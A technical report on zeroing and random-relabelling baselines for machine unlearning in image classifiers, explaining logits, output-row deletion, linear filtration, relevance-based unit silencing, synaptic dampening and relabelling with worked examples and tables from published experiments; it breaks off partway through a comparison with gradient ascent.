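# Zeroing and Poisoned Relabelling as Baselines for Machine Unlearning

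## What it means for a classifier to forget a class

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. Research on it grew out of privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have a company delete their data, but deleting the data does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) also lists copyright claims, outdated or toxic training material, and dangerous abilities as motives. The obvious remedy is to train a new model without the unwanted data. For a large model this is expensive and has to be repeated for each new request, so most research looks for cheaper ways to alter the existing model.

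Zeroing and poisoned relabelling are two of the simplest unlearning methods. Zeroing sets chosen weights, units or outputs of the network to zero, with no further training. Poisoned relabelling deliberately gives wrong labels to the images the network should forget, then trains the network further on them. Papers usually call this random labelling. Researchers have tried both methods mainly on image classifiers, where every image has a label and accuracy shows whether the model still recognises a class.

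### The parts of an image classifier

Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists its ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, so the network receives it as 3,072 numbers.

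Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, divide the network into two parts. All the layers except the last turn the 3,072 numbers into a feature vector $h$, a list of numbers that describes the image in terms useful for telling classes apart. The last layer holds one row of weights $w_k$ and one constant $b_k$ for each class $k$, and computes that class's score, or logit:

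$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The automobile logit is high when the feature vector points in roughly the same direction as the automobile row.

Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with three classes, in which logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The largest logit always gets the largest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all three doesn't change them. A classifier can therefore stop assigning an image to a class either because that class's logit fell or because another class's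 logit rose.

Training usually measures error with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the class on the label. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the label is chicken and 2.30 if it is dog. The slope of this loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the label, with the label written as 1 for the named class and 0 for the others. When the label is chicken, the slopes are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the chicken logit goes up and the other two go down. Moving the logits by these amounts would raise the probability of chicken from 0.69 to 0.78.

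In a real network the step changes weights, not logits directly. With a step size $\eta$, each output row changes by

$$\Delta w_k = -\eta\,(p_k - y_k)\,h$$

The row of the labelled class moves towards the image's feature vector, and every other row moves away from it in proportion to the probability that row's class had received. The same error signal passes back through the earlier layers and changes how they compute features. Poisoned relabelling uses the fact that this rule applies whether or not the label is true.

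### Forget set, retain set and retrained model

Suppose automobile is the class to remove. The forget set is then the 5,000 automobile training images, the retain set is the other 45,000, and the retained classes are the other nine. The retrained model is a network of the same design as the original, trained from scratch on the retain set alone. An unlearning method succeeds to the extent that the model it produces behaves like the retrained model.

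Two training runs on identical data end with different weights because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) therefore defines the goal of unlearning in terms of the distribution of models that retraining could produce. In practice, researchers compare the models' predictions rather than their weights.

Retraining on CIFAR-10 is fast enough to provide a reference for judging unlearning methods. In *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026) retrained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, in 33.8 minutes. The ten approximate methods they tested took between 0.59 and 7.62 minutes to remove one class. Saving half an hour doesn't make unlearning necessary, but working at this scale lets researchers check the results against a retrained model, which is often unavailable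 for very large models.

### A whole class or scattered images

An unlearning request might cover every automobile, or hundreds of photographs spread over all ten classes. The correct result differs between the two tasks. When Cai and colleagues removed one whole class, the retrained model classified 0.00% of the forget set correctly. When they removed a random 10% of the training images, the retrained model classified 95.11% of the removed images correctly, about the same as its 94.38% on test images.

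The second figure is unsurprising because thousands of other automobiles remained in the training data, and a network that has learned from them recognises most of the missing ones too, just as it recognises most test images. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) reports a similar result, with the retrained model scoring 94.28% on the removed images and the original model 100%. Correctly forgetting scattered images therefore lowers accuracy on them by about six points. A method that drove that accuracy to zero would leave the model much further from the retrained reference than it was before unlearning.

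When a whole class is forgotten, the correct accuracy on that class is zero. A model retrained on the other nine classes has no automobile output. If the programmer leaves the tenth output row in place, no training image carries its label, so every gradient step pushes its logit down. Any change that keeps the automobile logit below another class's logit will also give zero accuracy, whatever else it does to the network.

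The retrained model still has to assign automobile images to one of the other nine classes. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) found that it mostly labels them as trucks. These are errors under the dataset's definitions, since automobile covers sedans and SUVs and truck covers only big trucks, but they are natural errors for a network trained on trucks and never on cars. An unlearned model that spreads the same images evenly over the nine classes also has a forget accuracy of zero, but it does not behave like the retrained model.

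Class removal also seems to be easier for crude methods than removing a random sample. Cai and colleagues measured the angle between the weight change that most quickly raises the error on the forget set and the one that most quickly raises it on the retain set. The two directions overlapped only a little when the forget set was a whole class, but strongly when it was a random sample. When they overlap, gradient ascent, which trains the model further to raise its error on the forget set, can also raise its error on other data. After gradient ascent was used to remove a whole class, test accuracy was 83.00%, about 12 points below the retrained model. When random images were removed, test accuracy averaged 60.74% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points, so at least one run must have collapsed.

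### The usual measures

Forget accuracy is the unlearned model's accuracy on images of the forget class, and retained accuracy is its accuracy on images of the retained classes. Some papers measure these on training images, others on test images. *TraceHiding* (2025), a paper on location data, reports "unlearning accuracy", which is one minus the accuracy on the forget set, so higher is better.

Retained accuracy also needs a reference point. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) takes the original model as the ideal. The retrained model is a stricter standard, because nine classes are easier to tell apart than ten. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Gao and colleagues, the original model scored 93.98% on the retained classes, the retrained model 94.74% and a model after random labelling 92.93%. Random labelling therefore lost 1.05 points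 against the original model and 1.81 against the retrained one. In this report, collateral damage means the loss against the retrained model, wherever one exists.

A membership inference test uses a model's outputs to predict whether the model trained on an image. It works because networks tend to be more confident about images they trained on. In the version Mirlach and colleagues used, a score of 50% means the test does no better than chance at separating removed images from images the model never trained on. With a random 10% of CIFAR-10 as the removed images, the original model scored 59.50% and the retrained model 50.19%.

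Other papers report the test on a different scale, so their scores can't be compared directly with these. Cai and colleagues give the percentage of the forget set that the test classifies as not having been in the training data. The retrained model scores 100.00% after class removal but only 11.61% after the removal of random images, although in neither case was the model trained on its forget set. A score on this scale therefore has to be compared with the retrained model's score to be interpreted.

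The standard test is of little use for class removal. All ten methods that Cai and colleagues compared scored above 95% on it, including one that still classified a quarter of the forget set correctly. Gao and colleagues consider the test irrelevant to class forgetting and prefer to examine what remains inside the network. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues have similar doubts, but they keep the idea and redesign the test around the class nearest to the forgotten one, which is truck when the forgotten class is automobile. Both responses seem reasonable, because the first addresses whether the knowledge is still there and the second addresses whether an outsider could tell that the model once had it.

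The simplest measure is running time, which *TraceHiding* expresses as a speedup (retraining time divided by unlearning time). By that formula, the CIFAR-10 methods above were about 4 to 57 times as fast as retraining.

### What an average hides

Retained accuracy is an average over classes, and averages can conceal a great deal. Take nine retained classes with equally many test images, each at 94%. Let truck fall by 45 points, to 49%, and leave the other eight alone. Retained accuracy becomes

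$$\frac{8 \times 94 + 49}{9} = 89$$

The model now gets about half of all trucks wrong, but its average accuracy over the retained classes has dropped by 5 points. With $K$ classes, a fall of $d$ points in a single retained class lowers this average by $d/(K-1)$. On CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, the same 45-point fall would lower the average by less than half a point, which is easy to mistake for noise between training runs.

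The remedy is to report accuracy class by class, or at least separately for the classes most likely to lose accuracy. In experiments that delete half the images of a class such as oak tree, *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) reports one set of figures for the data as a whole and another for the affected class. It also plots the difference from the retrained model against each image's similarity to the removed data, which reveals damage concentrated on the most similar images.

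Summary scores that combine several measures add a second layer of averaging. Cai and colleagues add up the absolute differences from the retrained model in three accuracies. Their results for the removal of one CIFAR-10 class include two simple methods with similar totals:

| Model | Accuracy on retain set (%) | Forget accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
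| Retrained model | 99.99 | 0.00 | 95.15 | 0.00 |
| Further training on the retain set only | 98.22 | 24.94 | 92.68 | 29.18 |
| Gradient ascent | 88.03 | 0.84 | 83.00 | 24.95 |

The totals differ by about four points, but the two methods fail in opposite ways. Further training on the retain set barely reduced accuracy on the retained classes, but it left a quarter of the forget set correctly classified. Gradient ascent removed the class almost completely but lowered accuracy on the other classes by about 12 points.

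### What a baseline is for

A new unlearning method is usually more complicated than existing ones, so it has to beat a simple method, called a baseline, to justify the complexity. The new method's score can be placed on a scale between those of the baseline and the retrained model. Liu reports scores from a public unlearning contest held with the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. On the contest's measure of forgetting, the retrained model scored about 0.19, the baseline of plain gradient ascent about 0.06 and the winning entry about 0.12. The winner therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the baseline and the retrained model.

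Poisoned relabelling is also a baseline in *Delete and Retain* (2025), which removes classes from text classifiers. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, the retrained model scored 93.73% on the retained classes, the paper's own method 93.15% and random relabelling 83.45%. The 9.7-point gap between the paper's method and relabelling would overstate the method's advantage if relabelling could have scored higher with a more careful setup.

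The zeroing baseline requires no training, so a method that needs hours of computation should do visibly better. Poisoned relabelling changes only the labels and keeps the ordinary training procedure, so it is the natural baseline for any method that trains with a specially designed loss.

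## Setting parameters to zero

A programmer can zero weights in the last layer, where each class has its own row, or in earlier layers, where most weights serve several classes. The last layer is the easier place to start, because simple arithmetic gives the effect on every prediction.

### The output row

Suppose cat is the class to forget. If the programmer sets the cat row and its constant to zero, the cat logit becomes 0 for every image. Logits can be negative, so if every other logit for an image is below zero, the network will label that image as a cat, whatever it shows.

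The following example has three classes and a photograph of a truck:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | −3 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Original probabilities | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Logits after zeroing the cat row | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Probabilities after zeroing | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Probabilities after deleting the cat row | none | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The original network correctly classifies the image as a truck. Zeroing is meant to stop the network from predicting cat, but here it raises the cat logit from −3 to 0, and the network misclassifies the truck as a cat.

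Whether this happens depends on the overall level of the logits, which doesn't affect the original predictions. Adding 4 to all three logits gives 1, 2 and 3.5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zeroing the cat row now lowers the cat logit from 1 to 0, and the model still classifies the image as a truck.

In a network trained by plain gradient descent, such false positives should be rare. Each training step changes the row of class $k$ by $-\eta\,(p_k - y_k)\,h$. The probabilities and the label values each add up to 1, so the changes to all the rows add up to zero. The sum of the rows therefore stays at its random starting value, which is usually small, and the logits of any image average close to zero. If they average exactly zero, they can't all be negative, so a correctly classified truck can't be reclassified as a cat. In the example they average −1.8. Adam, a popular variant of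 gradient descent, scales the step for each weight separately, so it doesn't preserve the sum and the average can end up further from zero.

Zeroing the row can also fail to remove the class. For example, a clear photograph of a cat might have logits of 4 for cat, −1 for dog and −3 for truck. After zeroing, the logits are 0, −1 and −3, and the network still labels the image as a cat. This is less likely with ten classes, because all nine of the other logits would have to be negative.

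Deleting the row avoids both faults. Masking, which sets the cat logit to minus infinity before the softmax, has the same effect on predictions. The cat class gets a probability of zero, and the other classes share the total in their old proportions. The order of the remaining logits doesn't change, so every retained-class image that the network classified correctly stays correct, and some that it mistook for cats may become correct. Unlike deletion, masking leaves the cat row in the model file, so anyone who has the file can remove the mask and restore the class.

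Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, used row deletion as a baseline under the name "hiding". They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100, trained it further on CIFAR-10, and then tried to remove either a whole class or 100 images from one class. The accuracies below, in percent, follow from the errors they report:

| Model | Whole class: forget set | Whole class: test set | 100 images: forget set | 100 images: test set |
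|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 78.9 | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| Hiding | 0.0 | 79.0 | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| Random labels | 11.9 | 79.3 | 100.0 | 86.2 |

When the goal is to forget a whole class, hiding it matches the retrained model almost exactly. Even the retrained model loses several points, evidently because the test set still includes the forgotten class. Hiding does not work for forgetting only 100 images, because the model then never predicts their class, while the retrained model still classifies 80.7% of the deleted images correctly.

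Judged on accuracy alone, then, no method can remove a class much better than row deletion does. The objection is that row deletion leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) warn in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* that suppression in the last layer can be mistaken for forgetting. In tests by Golatkar and colleagues, the network quickly relearned a hidden class.

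### Filtering the logits

Row deletion also leaves a trace in the remaining logits. A network trained on airplanes learned to lower the bird and ship logits for airplane images, which a network trained without airplanes was not trained to do. Anyone who can read the logits might use this difference to tell the two networks apart.

In *Machine Unlearning*, Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) proposed linear filtration to remove the trace. The method replaces the last layer's weights with a linear mixture of those weights that gives the forgotten class's images whatever logits the programmer chooses.

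Number the $k$ classes from 0 to $k-1$ and let class 0 be the one to forget. For each class $j$, average the logits over its images to get a vector $a_j$ with $k$ entries. Put these vectors side by side as the columns of a square matrix:

$$A = (a_0 \mid a_1 \mid \dots \mid a_{k-1})$$

Let $\pi$ be the operation that drops a vector's first entry, which is the logit of the forgotten class. The new network should have $k-1$ logits. For the average image of a retained class they should be the old ones, $\pi(a_j)$. For the average image of the forgotten class they should equal a target vector $z$. These targets form a second matrix:

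$$B_z = (z \mid \pi(a_1) \mid \dots \mid \pi(a_{k-1}))$$

The filtration matrix $F_z$ has to turn each column of $A$ into the matching column of $B_z$, so $F_z A = B_z$. If $A$ has an inverse, the solution is

$$F_z = B_z A^{-1}$$

Multiplying the last layer's weight matrix $W$ by $F_z$ gives new weights $W_z = F_z W$. The programmer can then delete $W$, so the network contains no separate filter that someone could remove. Baumhauer and colleagues leave out the constants $b_k$ for simplicity.

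The effect on a single image is easier to see in another form. Let $\ell$ be the image's original logits and let $c_0$ be the first entry of $A^{-1}\ell$. This number measures how much of the forgotten class's average is needed to build $\ell$ out of the class averages. The filtered logits are

$$F_z\,\ell = \pi(\ell) + c_0\,\bigl(z - \pi(a_0)\bigr)$$

For the average image of the forgotten class, $c_0$ is 1. It averages 0 over the images of each retained class, but for individual images it can be positive or negative.

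The method's behaviour depends on $z$, and Baumhauer and colleagues tried four choices. With $z = \pi(a_0)$, which they call the naive method, the second term vanishes and the filter is plain row deletion. "Normalization", which they recommend, shifts every entry of $\pi(a_0)$ by the same amount so that the average matches that of the retained classes. "Randomization" draws the entries of $z$ from a normal distribution.

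"Zeroing" sets $z = 0$, which is different from setting the output row to zero. It removes the output row of the forgotten class and gives the average airplane a logit of 0 for each of the nine other classes, so each has probability one ninth. To do this, the filter subtracts $c_0\,\pi(a_0)$ from the logits of every image, including images of retained classes.

Suppose the average airplane has logits of 3 for bird and 1 for ship. A photograph of a bird has logits of 2.5 for bird and 2.0 for ship, and its $c_0$ is 0.5, perhaps because it shows a dark shape against the sky. Filtering with $z = 0$ subtracts 1.5 from the bird logit and 0.5 from the ship logit. This leaves 1.0 for bird and 1.5 for ship, so the predicted label changes from bird to ship. Normalization would have added the same number to both logits and kept the label as bird.

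To test the four choices, Baumhauer and colleagues trained 100 small convolutional networks on all of CIFAR-10 and another 100 without airplanes. They filtered the first group and recorded the logits of both groups on the test images. They then trained an attack program to identify which group a set of logits came from, using 70 networks from each group, and tested it on the remaining 30. They report the attack's advantage, defined as twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds one half, so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect identification. The ranges below cover three kinds of attack program.

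| Filter | Attack advantage on airplane images | Correct labels changed on retained classes (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row deletion | 0.46 to 0.61 | reference | 69.2 |
| Normalization | 0.09 to 0.15 | 0.0 | 69.2 |
| Randomization | 0.58 to 0.63 | 11.8 | 64.8 |
| Zeroing ($z = 0$) | 0.57 to 0.64 | 10.3 | 65.7 |

An advantage of 0.61 corresponds to an accuracy of about 80%, and 0.15 to about 57%. Zeroing lowers the network's accuracy by 3.5 points and does nothing to hide the airplane class. This makes sense because a network that has never trained on airplanes doesn't assign equal probability to the other nine classes when given an image of one, so uniform logits are as easy to spot as low ones.

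Normalization was less effective on other datasets. For handwritten digits, it reduced the advantage from about 0.6 to 0.33–0.44. For a set of 40 people's faces, with four people removed, it reduced the advantage from 0.47–0.57 to 0.38–0.46. Normalization needs little data, since ten images per class worked nearly as well as a thousand on CIFAR-10.

However, normalization improves on row deletion only when a network releases its logits. The attack programs used these logits, taken before the softmax. Normalization adds the same number to all of an image's remaining logits, and the softmax cancels it. A network that releases only probabilities therefore gives identical output after either method. Baumhauer and colleagues found that the average probabilities for airplane images after normalization lined up well with those of retrained networks. The same must be true after row deletion, which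 counts in its favour.

### Silencing hidden units

Zeroing can also reach into the network and switch off some of the units that compute the features. A unit is one element of a hidden layer, and its output for an image, called its activation, is one entry of that layer's list of numbers. In the last hidden layer, the activation $h_i$ of unit $i$ contributes $w_{k,i}\,h_i$ to the logit of every class $k$. Silencing the unit removes this contribution, so the logit changes by

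$$\Delta z_k = -\,w_{k,i}\,h_i$$

or minus the class's weight on the unit times the unit's activation. When the programmer silences several units, the changes add up.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 on a photograph of an automobile, and weights of 1.5 for automobile, 0.9 for truck and −0.4 for frog. Zeroing the unit lowers the automobile logit by 3.0 and the truck logit by 1.8, and raises the frog logit by 0.8. Automobile's lead over frog shrinks by 3.8, but its lead over truck shrinks by only 1.2. The unit probably responds to trucks as well, so the truck logit also falls on images of trucks. This is how zeroing a shared feature damages other classes. The formula is not exact for units in earlier layers, because the change passes through further layers before it reaches the logits.

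The result depends on which units the programmer picks. Silencing a random fraction $q$ of them changes each logit on average by

$$-q\,(z_k - b_k)$$

so, apart from the constants, all the logits shrink by the same proportion. This tends to preserve their order. Random zeroing therefore wears the network down without singling out a class. Picking by size has a similar defect. Engineers who compress networks often remove the smallest weights because the outputs hardly change without them, and for the same reason removing them forgets little. Removing the largest weights does change the outputs, but a large weight may serve any class.

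Relevance is a more suitable criterion. It measures how much a unit contributed to the score of the forget class on images of that class. For the last hidden layer, this contribution follows from the formula for $\Delta z_k$ and equals $w_{k,i}\,h_i$, where $k$ is the forget class.

### Neuronal path perturbation

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation*, built an unlearning method on this idea. They compute relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's predictions. It starts with the network's output for the forget class and distributes this amount backwards, layer by layer. If $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer, then unit $i$ receives

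$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Each unit in the next layer distributes its relevance $R_j$ among the units before it in proportion to their contributions, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. If we start from the forget class's logit and ignore the constant, the relevance of a unit in the last hidden layer is exactly $w_{k,i}\,h_i$, which is how much that logit would fall if the unit's activation were set to zero.

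The procedure then takes four steps:

1. Run a few dozen images of the forget class through the network and compute the relevance of every unit in one fully connected layer, usually the one before the output.
2. For each image, list the $N$ units with the highest relevance.
3. Count how many of these lists each unit appears in, which reduces the influence of any one unusual image.
4. Take the units with the highest counts, up to a chosen share of the layer, and set their incoming weights to zero.

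A unit whose incoming weights are all zero has the same activation for every image. With the common activation function ReLU, which turns negative values into 0, that activation is 0 unless the unit's bias is positive. Chang and colleagues did not alter the output layer because they thought that would only suppress the class's output.

They tested the method on MNIST (28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They compared it with methods that included random labels and a variant of it that adds random noise to the selected units instead of silencing them. Each cell lists the forget accuracy, then the retained accuracy, both as fractions.

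| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.00 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.96 | 0.00 / 0.82 |
| Random labels | 0.00 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 0.82 |
| Zeroing relevant units | 0.00 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.82 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.95 / 0.79 | 0.21 / 0.56 |
| Laplace noise | 0.21 / 0.53 | 0.99 / 0.71 | 0.00 / 0.29 |

On CIFAR-10, the model still classified 3% of the forget class correctly after zeroing, and its accuracy on the retained classes was 97%, one point above the retrained model. Random labels removed the forget class completely but left accuracy on the retained classes six points below the retrained model. On the other two datasets, the two methods performed almost equally well. Zeroing was much faster, taking 14 seconds on CIFAR-10 compared with 108 for random labels and 484 for retraining. On CIFAR-100, zeroing took half a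 second, while random labels took about two minutes and retraining took about ten minutes.

For mini-ImageNet, they removed one class out of 1,000 from VGG-16, an older and larger network. Zeroing reached a forget accuracy of 0.00 and a retained accuracy of 0.83, the same as retraining, in 1.35 seconds instead of 48 minutes. No other approximate method, including random labels, did well on both measures. The one with the highest retained accuracy, 0.80, had a forget accuracy of 0.53, and the one with the lowest forget accuracy, 0.03, had a retained accuracy of 0.64.

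Both noise variants had a retained accuracy of 0.00 on mini-ImageNet, but the Gaussian one still classified 91% of the forget class correctly, so it probably predicts the forget class for nearly all images. Yet it received a perfect score on the paper's membership inference test, which is one more reason to distrust such tests for class removal. The comparison may also be unfair to noise in general, because Chang and colleagues fixed its standard deviation at 1.0, which may be far too large for these networks.

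The amount of zeroing matters more than the headline results suggest. The next table gives forget accuracy and retained accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the share of silenced units grows, with $N = 150$ and the basic version of relevance propagation:

| Share of units silenced | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 15% | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
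| 25% | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.06 | 0.97 |

Silencing a tenth of the layer leaves two thirds of the class's images correctly classified. The headline result required silencing a quarter of the layer, a large share for one class in ten. With the same kind of network, CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet needed only about 10%. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A network with few classes to separate has spare units, which can make up for the silenced ones. Redundancy would also explain why silencing a quarter of the layer hardly affects the retained classes. But with another version of relevance propagation, silencing 30% of the units reduced retained accuracy to 0.93.

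Longer lists of candidate units did not always work better. On MNIST, silencing 12% of the layer cut forget accuracy to 0.13 when each image contributed its top 50 units, but only to 0.89 when it contributed its top 100. Chang and colleagues think the longer lists included less relevant units. Long lists also make the counts less informative, because many units appear in every list and tie for first place.

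The experiments don't include the obvious control, which is to zero the same number of randomly chosen units. The tests of different relevance rules partly make up for this, and they show that forgetting depends heavily on which units are zeroed. On MNIST, zeroing 20% of the layer reduced forget accuracy to 0.001 with the basic rule but only to 0.83 with PatternAttribution, one of the alternatives. Retained accuracy was 0.97 in both cases.

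The forget accuracies are also open to doubt. The method is "zero-shot" in the sense that it uses no training data, so Chang and colleagues took the images for the relevance analysis from the test set (36 images of the digit 1 for MNIST and 33 images for mini-ImageNet). They also measured forget accuracy on test images, and they don't state that they excluded the ones used to pick the units. If the two sets overlap, the reported forget accuracies could be too low, because the selection fits those particular images. The effect on MNIST should be small, since its test set has over a thousand images of the digit 1, but it could be larger where the class has few test images. Retained accuracy doesn't have this problem, because the selection used no images from the retained classes.

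### Shrinking weights instead of zeroing them

A unit's relevance to the forget class doesn't measure its value to other classes, so a unit that matters equally to automobiles and trucks ranks as high as one that matters only to automobiles. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) compares the two kinds of importance for each weight in the network instead of for whole units.

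Their measure of importance comes from the Fisher information matrix. For a weight $\theta_i$ and a set of images $D$, the matrix's diagonal entry is the average squared slope of the log-probability:

$$F_{D,i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

A large value means that a small change in the weight would noticeably change the network's predictions on those images.

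Foster and colleagues develop their method by fixing two cruder ones. The first would zero every weight that has any importance for the forget set. This would certainly remove the class, but it would also wreck the rest of the network, because nearly all weights have some importance for nearly all images. The second improves on this by zeroing a weight only if its importance for the forget set is more than $\alpha$ times its importance for the retain set. This spares the shared weights, but it treats a weight just above the threshold the same as one a hundred times above it.

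Selective synaptic dampening, the final version, shrinks the selected weights instead of zeroing them. If $F_{f,i}$ is a weight's importance for the forget set and $F_{D,i}$ its importance for the whole training set, the rule is

$$\theta_i \;\to\; \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda\,F_{D,i}}{F_{f,i}},\,1\right)\theta_i \quad \text{if } F_{f,i} > \alpha\,F_{D,i}$$

and all other weights stay as they are. Using the whole training set in place of the retain set changes the numbers little when the forget set is small. It also means that the programmer can compute $F_{D,i}$ once, store it and discard the training data.

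In practice the shrinking comes close to zeroing. For ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets, Foster and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 and $\lambda$ to 1. The rule then selects only weights whose ratio $F_{f,i}/F_{D,i}$ is above 10 and divides each by its ratio, so every selected weight loses more than 90% of its size. For a dataset of celebrity faces, with $\alpha$ at 50 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, each selected weight keeps less than 0.2% of its size. Foster and colleagues argue that the graded rule is better than zeroing the weights above a threshold, but they don't test zeroing. At these settings the difference may be slight, and much of the method's success could come from how it selects weights.

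Removing the class rocket from CIFAR-100 changed only 1.7% of the weights. The table gives retained accuracy in percent for ResNet-18. The relabelling method uses random labels, and CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones. Forget accuracy was 0.00 in every case except the original model.

| Class removed | Original | Retrained | Relabelling | Dampening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
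| Rocket (CIFAR-100) | 76.27 | 72.83 | 73.34 | 74.54 |
| Mushroom (CIFAR-100) | 76.28 | 72.90 | 73.56 | 75.59 |
| Vehicles 2 (CIFAR-20) | 82.69 | 82.11 | 81.13 | 82.97 |
| One person (faces) | 98.52 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 98.42 |

Dampening stays close to the original model, losing at most 1.7 points here. It beats the retrained model on the first three tasks largely because the original model did too. Foster and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ by searching on the rocket and vehicles classes, but the mushroom result is just as good, so the settings seem to carry over. On a Vision Transformer, a larger network of a different design, removing the vehicles class lowered retained accuracy more, from 95.73% to 93.12%, compared with 94.85% for retraining.

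Foster and colleagues also tested the method that Golatkar and colleagues had proposed in place of hiding. It adds noise to weights that matter little to the retain set. In the original paper, it raised a small network's error on the retain set by only 2.6 points, but on ResNet-18 it reduced retained accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 1.18%. Noise did far more damage than removal, as in the experiments of Chang and colleagues, although the two methods select weights differently.

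Dampening works on individual weights, so it doesn't have to remove a whole class. When the forget set was 100 random CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on them was 93.61% after dampening, 94.10% after retraining and 59.04% after relabelling. Accuracy on the retained data after dampening was 88.68%, nearly three points below the retrained model, with a standard deviation of 3.36 points between runs. When a class was hidden instead, the model misclassified all 100 of the images that Golatkar and colleagues wanted to remove.

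The whole operation took about two minutes on CIFAR-100, compared with half an hour for retraining. Most of those two minutes went into computing each weight's importance over the full training set. The method includes no further training that could repair accidental damage. Each new unlearning request shrinks more weights, and Foster and colleagues expect accuracy on the retained data to decline eventually if the requests keep coming.

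## Training on deliberately wrong labels

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, describe an early and well-known version of poisoned relabelling. To remove a class, the programmer takes four steps:

1. Collect every training image of the forget class.
2. Replace each label with a wrong one chosen at random.
3. Continue training the existing network on the altered dataset with the usual loss.
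4. Stop after a few epochs (passes through the data).

In this version the altered dataset still includes the retained images with their true labels, while other papers train on the relabelled images alone. To remove a few images instead of a whole class, Graves and colleagues replace each one with a small number of wrongly labelled copies. The owner has to keep the unwanted images until the unlearning is finished, but EU law allows up to a month for deletion.

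Graves and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the forget class was very low within two epochs and almost zero after five, while accuracy on the other classes stayed high. When they instead continued training without the forget class, the network still classified about 40% of that class correctly after ten epochs, so most of the drop came from the wrong labels rather than the extra training.

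They also tried to reconstruct the digit 3 from a network trained on MNIST, by adjusting an image until the network was confident that it showed a 3. One epoch of relabelling made the reconstructions unrecognisable. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack works backwards from the output for 3 and can fail merely because that output has stopped responding.

Graves and colleagues call relabelling simply "unlearning". They use "amnesiac unlearning" for a different method, which stores the weight changes from each training batch and later subtracts those from batches with unwanted data.

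### Why the class disappears so fast

Let $p$ be the network's probabilities for an image and $q$ the new label, written as 1 for the chosen wrong class $r$ and 0 for every other class. The loss and its slope at each logit have the same form as in ordinary training:

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -\log p_r, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

By the end of ordinary training, the slopes are tiny because $p$ almost equals the true label for nearly all the training images. Replacing a true label with a wrong one makes the same prediction a confident error, so the slopes jump almost to their maximum.

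Suppose the network gives a photograph of an automobile probabilities of 0.98 for automobile, 0.015 for truck and 0.005 for frog. The loss is 0.02 with the true label and 5.30 with the label frog. With the frog label, the slopes of the loss with respect to the three logits are 0.98, 0.015 and −0.995, so the first training step pushes the automobile logit down and the frog logit up almost equally strongly.

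Gradient ascent keeps the true label and increases the loss instead of reducing it. Its first step changes the three logits in proportion to −0.02, 0.015 and 0.005, so the automobile logit changes about a fiftieth as much as it does under relabelling. The next table shows the automobile logit under both methods, with a step size of 1 and each step applied directly to the logits instead of the weights.

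| Step | Change when the label is frog | Change under gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.98 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.74 | −0.02 |
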